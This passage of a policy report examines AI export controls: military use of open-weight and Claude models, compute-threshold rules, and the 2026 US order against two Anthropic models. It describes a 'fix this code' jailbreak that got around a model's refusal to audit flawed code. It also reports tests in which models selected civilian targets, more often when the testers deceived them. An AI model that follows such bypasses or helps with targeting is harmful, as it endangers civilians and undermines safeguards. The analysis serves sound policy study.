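Cody argues that no export rule could have prevented the 2025 campaign, because a request to test a network for its owner looks the same as a request to attack it. That is largely true of a single prompt. But a provider can look at an account's behaviour over weeks, and Anthropic did find this group, though only after the group had broken into some of its targets. Banned users can also return. In a separate case involving research on viruses, an operator Anthropic banned in May 2026 was back within days.

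### Chinese military use of open-weight models

Chinese military researchers can avoid such bans by downloading a model's weights. The best-known early example is ChatBIT, which Reuters reported on in November 2024. Six Chinese researchers, some from two institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the army's main research body, had described the tool in a paper that June. They had further trained an early version of Meta's Llama, with 13 billion weights, to answer military questions and help with intelligence and operational decisions.

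The researchers wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not say how they had measured performance or whether the tool was in service. Meta replied that its terms prohibited military use and that the Chinese army had no authorisation, but the company could not enforce those terms on a copy in Beijing. Meta also pointed out that the researchers had used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount for the field.

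Llama saved the researchers from having to train a model from scratch, but the episode is weak evidence that Llama strengthened the Chinese army. A military institute experimented with an old and fairly small model when Chinese companies were already releasing open-weight models of their own.

By 2025 the Chinese army had turned to Chinese models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen of the army's tenders mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had presented a self-driving military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they thought would take human planners 48 hours.

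These reports are stronger evidence of military interest than of military use. A tender shows what a unit wants to buy, and an arms maker has an incentive to promote its product. The university measured how fast its system assessed the scenarios, which is little evidence of how good the assessments were. The reports do show that the Chinese army no longer depended on an American company for a model to run on its own networks. China proposed its own restrictions on AI exports in October 2026, but these would not keep Chinese models from Chinese forces.

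Chinese defence researchers nevertheless continued to use Claude. Anthropic describes one with links to several research institutions, including the academy whose institutes had helped build ChatBIT. This researcher used Claude to develop about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, and revised them through 12 versions. The software estimated how well jamming would work, ranked an opponent's sites by value and vulnerability, and assigned aircraft to jam them. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar and several air bases.

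The researcher also connected the software to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic does not identify that model, but it presumably had downloadable weights. The researcher could then use Claude to write the program and the internal model to work inside it, where Anthropic could not see what it was doing. Banning the account cut off access to Claude, but the software could probably still use the internal model.

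A person who already had a private model still evaded Anthropic's controls to use Claude, so Claude was probably better at the difficult programming. This is among the best evidence that an American model added something the available alternatives did not, but it is only one person's choice, and habit or convenience may explain part of it. Another user in China, whom Anthropic associates with a defence manufacturer, had Claude draft and criticise a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, which mostly made the paperwork faster.

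The distinction between American and Chinese models has also become less clear. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, and says it counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude by Alibaba between May and July 2026. Alibaba used the answers to help train its Qwen models. An army that downloads Qwen may therefore benefit from Claude without contacting Anthropic. Nobody has shown how much of Qwen's usefulness to an army comes from Claude.

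Some customers of Chinese companies were using Claude without knowing it. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, had uploaded footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek forwarded requests from someone working with data from a Russian defence agency. A company can forward requests only if users send them through its online service. An army that runs a Chinese model's weights on a closed network gets that model's own answers and shares no data with the Chinese company or Anthropic.

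### Will the models identify targets?

The cases show what some users obtained, but not how often a model would refuse such a request. The testing company Vals AI examined this in November 2026 with 14 models from eight developers. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) describes three exercises that used drone and satellite images. The models marked civilians as military targets, as well as the school in Minab that American missiles had hit in February.

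Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes an exercise in which a model received pictures from a simulated drone, reported whether a person was below and chose the next point to visit. After some of the reports, the researchers showed it a picture of the aftermath. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that one picture looked like a scene with casualties, decided that this was fine and continued to the next point. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received such pictures after 20 of its reports.

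Every model tested selected targets at least some of the time, and about half did so as soon as the researchers asked, according to *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets* (Terrill, 2026). *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each selected at least one target 71 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. When the researchers misled the models about the purpose of the task, the rate rose to 82 percent for Sonnet and 92 percent for Astra.

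Classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, blocked none of the researchers' requests. The only protection came from the model's own training, and a simple deception overcame most of it. Anthropic says it has recently introduced classifiers for explosives and weapons development, but these may not cover a request to mark objects in a photograph, which resembles much harmless work.

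Vals AI tested whether the models would select targets, but not how accurately they would do so in the real world. Armies already have image-recognition programs for this task, such as Maven in the United States. A large model on a distant server is also a poor choice for a drone when the enemy is jamming its radio link. And a model that often selects ambulances and surrendering soldiers would be of little use to a force that wants to hit military targets.

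Models may help more at an earlier stage, when an army prepares its own software. According to EconoTimes, the researchers warned that models could help produce training data for autonomous targeting systems. An engineer could have a language model label thousands of images, then use them to train a small program that runs on a drone. This would save a poor or hurried force a lot of manual work. American companies could not prevent this simply by making their models refuse more often, since Vals AI found that Chinese models also selected targets.

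Anthropic has run simulated tests of related skills, such as locating people from fragments of information and engineering a drone to hit a moving target, and reports steady improvement. Its older estimates of what Claude adds may therefore understate what the newest models can do, particularly since all the weapons and naval cases involved models less capable than Fable or Mythos.

### Will they produce controlled technical data?

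The Law Reform Institute, an American policy organisation, tested whether public models would produce information that US arms regulations treat as technical data. Its researchers worked with a specialist who had previously made such classifications for the State Department, and questioned models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapons on the US Munitions List. Every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*.

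The researchers asked plain questions and did not try to get around safeguards, so a determined user would probably get more. They kept the categories secret to avoid giving readers a guide. They describe the test as a proof of concept, meaning it shows that the models can produce such information, but not how often they do.

If the classifications are right, the companies could face serious consequences. The researchers argue that a company that lets a foreign user prompt its model exports the answer, even though no weights have moved. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model. Yet the company often cannot tell who the user is, and an expert may need hours to decide whether one answer is controlled. Neither the State Department nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance when the researchers wrote.

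A company might reply that its model had only repeated public information, which the regulations exempt. The researchers answer that a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and that answering one user is not publication. Their argument is legally sound, but it does not establish how much a foreign army gains. The arms regulations exempt so little public material that an answer can count as controlled even if engineers in Iran or China have known its contents for years.

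The researchers also did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct. A wrong figure in a guidance program can delay its user by months, while a correct one could save as much time. A better test would give two groups of engineers the same harmless but comparable design problem, let only one group use the model, and build what both groups produce. The cell in Yemen came closest to such a trial when it fired its rocket, but Anthropic does not report whether the fault lay in Claude's code, in the hardware or in how the cell combined them.

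## The 2025 US rule on model weights and the return to controlling chips

In January 2025 the United States put the weights of advanced AI models on its export control list for the first time. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January, five days before President Biden left office. It covered closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, and extended existing controls on the advanced chips used to train and run AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the rule. In November 2026 BIS removed the entry for weights and issued a new rule that restricts chips but not models.

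The reasons for the Diffusion Rule were partly military. Its opening pages, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cite an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which found that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), "countries of concern" were already using AI, including American models, in such ways. For commercial reasons, the administration also wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails." Because restricting exports for security would limit American market share, the rule sorted countries into groups and treated each differently.

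### What the entry covered

The new control-list entry, 4E091, covered the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*. An operation is one addition or multiplication. The count included initial training and all later training, but not collecting and preparing data.

Published weights were exempt, in line with the EAR's general treatment of published technology. BIS also exempted closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best downloadable model using the most efficient published methods. If matching that model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a closed model trained with fewer needed no licence under the entry. This threshold could rise as published models improved, but it was not supposed to fall when training became more efficient.

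Withholding a model from the Chinese army achieves little if the army can download one at least as good. But the best published model could come from any country, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American control by releasing a stronger one. The exemption also compared models by amount of training instead of ability, so a company with secret, more efficient methods could have stayed under the limit with a model better than anything published.

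### Counting the operations

The entry's technical notes explain how to estimate the count. They take a simple layer in which each of I inputs connects to each of O outputs, so that it has N = I × O weights. To process one piece of data, the program multiplies by each weight once and adds the result to a total, which takes 2N operations. To learn from its error, it then works backwards through the layer, which takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes

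operations = 6 × N × D.

For a language model, D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. Suppose Heron, the imaginary Californian model, has 400 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered it. A successor with twice the weights and twice the data would need four times as many operations, or 1.44 × 10²⁶, and the rule would have covered it unless a published model was already capable enough to exempt it.

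The number of weights alone can be a poor guide to how much computation a model's training takes. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these N is roughly the number in use. A model with two trillion weights would be five times Heron's size. If it used 100 billion of them at a time, training it on Heron's data would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the number Heron took.

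Some military work used a model far below the threshold. The Llama model that Chinese researchers turned into ChatBIT had 13 billion weights. Even if Meta had trained it on two trillion tokens, the same arithmetic gives a total of about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, less than one six-hundredth of the threshold. In any case, Meta had already published the weights.

### Retrained and copied models

Anyone who retrained a published model could export the result freely if the retraining took no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25 percent of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. If Heron's successor were the best published model, and matching it took 1.44 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be 3.6 × 10²⁵. An arms company could then give the successor as much additional training as the original Heron received, and the result would still fall outside the entry.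 Few military customers would need nearly that much. ITAR could still apply to the retrained weights if they were specific to a weapon.

The rule made no such allowance for controlled closed models. A controlled model remained controlled after someone abroad fine-tuned or compressed it, according to AGORA's unofficial archive copy of the regulatory text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

The rule also addressed distillation. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it. A small model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations but learned mostly from the answers of Heron's closed successor would have counted as taking about 1.47 × 10²⁶ operations.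 In principle, this could have covered a Chinese model distilled from Claude. But if the Chinese company then published the weights, as Alibaba does with many of its Qwen models, the entry would no longer have applied.

### Who could receive the weights

The rule required a licence to send controlled weights to any country, but made exceptions for the United States' closest partners. The law firm Gibson Dunn's guide, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), describes three tiers of countries.

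| Group | Examples | Controlled weights | Most advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | Generally no licence needed | Generally no licence needed |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland | Presumption of denial | Presumption of approval up to a quota |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Iran, Russia | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

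Each country in the middle group had a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance" from 2025 to 2027. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the White House estimated that 26.9 million units equalled about 1,700 advanced chips. At that rate, each country's quota equalled about 50,000 chips. Data-centre companies that met strict security standards could apply for separate allowances.

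A company's home country mattered as well as the weights' destination. An Indian company could not easily obtain controlled weights even for an office in London, but a company from one of the 19 favoured countries could keep such weights in India if its data centre there was secure enough. The rule also waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to permanent employees of companies from those countries, so Heron's developer could have kept its Indian engineer.

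BIS also claimed authority over foreign models trained on chips that fell under American rules. Gibson Dunn calls the scope of this claim "breathtaking", since few advanced closed models anywhere would have fallen outside it, and doubts that BIS could have enforced it abroad.

The rule barely restricted remote access to models. Its guidelines for approved data centres explicitly allowed them to let foreign customers use a model over the internet. The rule would have changed little about the Israeli military's use of OpenAI's models, because Microsoft, as an American company, could have kept controlled weights in its own secure data centre, even in Israel, and let the military send prompts to the model. It also would not have stopped the users in Iran, Yemen and Russia who opened accounts with Anthropic. The rule made it harder to transfer or steal weights, but no foreign army in the known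 military cases obtained closed weights from an American company without permission.

### Training compute as a measure of danger

BIS chose training compute, the amount of computing used to train a model, because it considered this a reasonable proxy for the model's performance. A developer can calculate training compute from its own records, whereas testing what a model can do for an army is slow and open to dispute. The 10²⁶ figure came from a 2023 executive order by Biden, and China used the same figure in its export proposal of October 2026.

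Gupta and Reddie (2026), of the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *The LLM Mirage* that the measure misses much of the danger. They point out that Ukraine uses models with only millions of weights, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. Zhousidun, a set of images compiled in China, is designed for training software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such systems fall far below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover them.

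This is a good reason not to treat the threshold as a boundary between harmless and dangerous AI, but it is a weaker objection to the rule itself, which concerned models that can write software, search for security flaws and help with many kinds of weapon. No control on weights is likely to stop an army from training a small image classifier on its own pictures. A stronger objection to the rule is that companies keep learning to do more with less computing. Gupta and Reddie cite DeepSeek's R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, strong Chinese models trained on chips that complied with American export limits.

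Gupta and Reddie would replace the threshold with regular tests of what models can do and a definition of weaponisation based on intent and effects. Their definition includes systems that give one side a decisive advantage through intelligence analysis or logistics, or that "materially facilitate" such effects. Read broadly, it could cover most frontier models, since all of them can help analyse intelligence. A licensing office would still need a simple way to decide which models to test first, and it could use training compute for that.

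### Twenty-two months in the regulations

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with its main requirements until 15 May. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. According to Gupta and Reddie, the Commerce Department described the rule as burdensome for industry and damaging to diplomatic relations. They complain that the department did not address the military risks the rule was meant to reduce. Chip and AI executives and European Union officials had objected from the start. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the favoured countries, and Cyprus was in the same group as China and Russia.

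The US government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but this did not repeal it, and accounts that say the rule ended then are wrong about the law. The control list dated 12 August 2026 still contained the whole of 4E091, including its threshold, exemptions and worldwide licence requirement. That June, while the entry was still on the list, the government had imposed a separate export order on two Anthropic models.

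Some of the rule's licence exceptions were available from the day of publication, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies could therefore use parts of a rule whose restrictions never applied in practice. Morrison Foerster writes that it was unclear which parts remained valid for the 18 months after the May announcement. A company that sent controlled weights to India in 2026 without a licence broke the written rule but could rely on BIS's promise not to enforce it.

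The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 removed 4E091, along with the worldwide licence requirement and several of the exceptions. It kept an exception for chip manufacturing and still applied American rules worldwide to advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

### The November 2026 rule

The new rule addresses a way around the existing chip controls. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips without a licence could rent them in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based, or with an ultimate parent based, in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. BIS will consider each application individually, without the presumption of denial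 that the 2025 rule applied to this group.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 chips at the White House's earlier conversion rate. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that work together as a single system. A Malaysian data centre that rented 1,000 such chips to a Chinese company would exceed it, even if the work were split between two linked sites. If the company instead rented 500 chips from each of two unrelated providers, each rental would apparently stay below the limit, although training one model across unconnected sites is slow and awkward.

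The requirement also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already served such companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about whether past arrangements were legal could be challenged. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social networks show their users. Because the same chips can also train a language model, the exemption depends on the operator knowing what its customer is doing with them.

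Another provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

BIS justifies these restrictions on military grounds, arguing that rented computing power can train and run models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction and more effective conventional weapons, and that support cyber-espionage, sabotage of computer systems and disinformation. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the purpose is to bring the treatment of remote computing into line with existing controls on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Those controls were not uniformly strict, however. In December 2025, as Gupta and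 Reddie recount, the administration had allowed sales of H200-class chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

### Why computing power is not the same as a model

A company that rents chips supplies its own program and weights. It can use the chips to train a new model, retrain one it has downloaded, or run a model for thousands of users. Someone who uses Claude over the internet gets only Claude's answers, under safeguards that Anthropic chose and can change. The November rule restricts renting chips but not using a model over the internet, so it also would not have affected the accounts in Iran, Yemen and Russia.

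Training and use also need very different amounts of computing. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, the 760 chips at the new limit would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A company that wants to train a frontier model within months needs tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, so a limit on chips can seriously delay it.

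An army that only wants to use a finished model needs far fewer chips. By the 2025 rule's arithmetic, running a model takes about 2N operations per token, because the model does not have to learn from its errors. The Pentagon's use peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day during the Iran war. For a model of Heron's size, that would take 1.6 × 10²² operations, which about 460 of these chips could perform in a day. If the chips achieved only 10 percent of their top speed, the army would need about 1,850. The actual number would depend on the model's size, which the Pentagon has not disclosed, and on how unevenly the requests arrived. The estimate suggests that one or two thousand chips could meet a large military's wartime demand once it had the weights.

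Limits on chips are therefore better at slowing the development of new models than at keeping an army from using existing ones. Limits on weights can keep a particular closed model from a rival, but they do not stop the rival from training its own or downloading another. A single leak also defeats them permanently, whereas a country that depends on foreign chips must keep buying or renting more as models grow and old chips wear out. The Diffusion Rule combined both kinds of limit, but since November the control list has contained only the limits on chips. BIS can still restrict a model because of its end use or by writing to the company.

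### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule's licence requirement applies to the export or transfer of a chip, because BIS has not treated remote use as an export. This leaves a gap, since someone in Shanghai can use a chip that never leaves a data centre in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the EAR, so that BIS could require a licence for remote use.

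The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. It does not appear to have become law, and BIS based the November rule on the movement of chips, as existing law required. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The act could eventually affect models as well as chips. If BIS put weights back on the control list, it might use the new power to require a licence for foreign customers who only send prompts and never receive the weights, a requirement the Diffusion Rule did not include.

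## The June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models

The US government never enforced its control on model weights, but in June 2026 it used export law against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The order covered only foreigners and lasted 18 days, but for the first two weeks no customer anywhere could use either model.

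### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending computer systems. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic had judged an earlier version, Mythos Preview, too good at finding software flaws for general release. Fable 5 had similar abilities, with only its safeguards to prevent the public from using them.

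Classifiers did much of this by screening each exchange. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers blocked clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and many that were probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests in the safety margin, from narrow ones, which unlock a particular harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. It had warned at launch that no model was likely to resist every attempt.

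Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the safeguards. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. It is unclear why Amazon tested Fable or when it first told Anthropic about the finding. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the method, based on a blog post by Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Fable refused to examine some flawed code for security problems but agreed to repair it. It had to find the flaws to repair them, so an attacker could use the repairs to learn where the flaws were.

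Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to the White House and to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. President Trump had already signed an executive order on 2 June setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the order.

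### From the letter to the withdrawal

Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and the two sides disagree about what followed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, posted the administration's account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he claimed that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had issued the export control "reluctantly" after Amodei declined.

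Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives conflicting accounts from an administration official and a source close to Anthropic. The source said that officials gave no details in the first call and just asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The official complained that the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. The source denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The two accounts may describe the same calls. If Anthropic would not withdraw its newest product within 90 minutes based on a phone description, officials could have seen that as a refusal to act.

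At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the main provision, which required Anthropic until further notice to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located." Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic disabled both models for all users that night and left its other models running.

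Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions could now use it, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The new letter mentioned no change for Fable. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the danger that a model would reach someone other than its intended user), and Lutnick had found the safeguards appropriate. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* notes that he kept the right to change the scope of the licence requirement.

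Mythos came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable. It went only to institutions on a government-approved list, while anyone could open an account for Fable and try to get round its safeguards.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick explained on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Mythos did not return to all its former users immediately. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence to serve its other partners, including foreign ones, but it was still coordinating with the government over their access.

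### What Anthropic agreed to

The technical fix was one new classifier. Anthropic reports that it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, notifies the user, and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. She looks too pessimistic about whether it could be fixed, but the false alarms bear out her warning about the effect on defenders.

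Anthropic also made four commitments to the government, partly building on cooperation that had begun nearly two years earlier:

- For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help them with tests before a broad release.
- It will promptly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test new safeguards, and show them its reports on threats before publication.
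- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

None of these commitments gives the government a formal veto over a release. Lutnick had written more broadly on 26 June that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not say what would happen if they disagreed about a release.

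Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right, and high on the last after newspapers described it. A government would still have to decide how to weigh the scores and what total justifies withdrawing a model.

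### How dangerous the bypass was

The administration regarded the bypass as very serious. Sacks objected that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, and he found it hard to understand how a jailbreak "allowing operability of a cyber weapon" could not be serious (New Kerala, 2026). An administration official went further, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. If that was true, the government had good reason to act within hours, because anyone with a Fable account might have obtained a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

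Anthropic said the bypass had revealed only a few simple, already known flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. In a later post, it added that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Writing such code is closer to an attack than listing flaws is.

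Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with Amazon's report and ordinary accounts could repeat them, so the company would risk being caught if it misreported the results.

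Moussouris agreed with the company's main point, that the technique did not unlock what made Mythos unusual, its ability to find several flaws and link them into a complete attack without human help. She considered repairing code and writing tests for the repairs the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. About 100 security professionals argued in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Although Moussouris had come to the case through Anthropic and many defenders wanted the models back for their own work, their evidence is more specific than anything the administration published in those weeks.

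Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined Fable's safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reports their view correctly, the department's own specialists did not think the original safeguards had failed badly, which weakens the administration's case. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the US lifted the controls.

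All these comparisons concern flaws that people had already found, so they cannot show whether the same technique would have helped an attacker find new ones. Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a better test in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Testers would attack real, unrepaired code containing a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. One tester would use Fable with Amazon's technique, the others would use the two weaker models, and none would know where to look. If the person with Fable did no better, the bypass added nothing. The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon demonstrated, but only a test of this kind could show how much more a skilled attacker might have obtained.

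### Why American users lost access too

The "foreign persons" covered by the order included people living in the United States on work visas. An internet address can suggest that a customer is in Seattle, but not whether the customer is an American or a Canadian on a work visa. Checking passports would not be enough either, because a Canadian with US permanent residency counts as an American for this purpose. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

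Business customers would have been even harder to sort. Greenberg Traurig explains that many companies connect Claude to their own software, which sends requests automatically. A sales program in Chicago might forward a question from an employee in Mumbai without Anthropic seeing who asked it. Each customer would have had to trace which of its employees, contractors and programs could reach the two models. Anthropic would have had to rely on their answers and would have faced penalties if they were wrong.

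The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that this could have denied model access to some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The order also shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which helps Anthropic test its models.

With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have kept Fable available to Americans who proved their status. The legal risk is enough to explain why it shut down access, though Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks in passing that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The 26 June letter largely avoided the need to check each user's nationality by approving whole institutions together with their foreign employees.

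The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The shutdown is partial evidence against this, since Anthropic stopped worldwide use of both models within hours by switching off access at its servers. No government could recall a shipment of chips so quickly. However, Anthropic had no way to block some users without blocking everyone.

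### Why comparable models stayed online

GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, yet Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. Three days later, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick in a letter whether he had measured every model against the same standard. They also asked whether open-weight models could do the same things (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

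The administration could answer that bypassing Fable's safeguards would be more dangerous than bypassing GPT-5.5's, because a complete bypass would give an attacker something close to Mythos, the first model to complete both simulated networks that Britain's institute uses to test hacking ability. This reasoning is sound, but it justifies the order only if Amazon's technique gave access to those abilities or seemed likely to lead to a method that would.

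In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, describes two tests for when a model needs control. The first is whether the model adds much to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, and on the public evidence Fable did not. The second is whether the model has a dangerous ability at all, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. Under the second test, the government should have restricted several other models as well. It may have applied the first test to Fable and disagreed with Anthropic about the facts, but it never published a standard.

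Bad relations probably played some part. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and after the June order Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved he had been right to expel the company. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration considered Moussouris a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her as reviewer may have contributed to the order. These remarks show that the two sides distrusted each other, but they do not show that Lutnick would have treated a friendlier company with the same problem differently.

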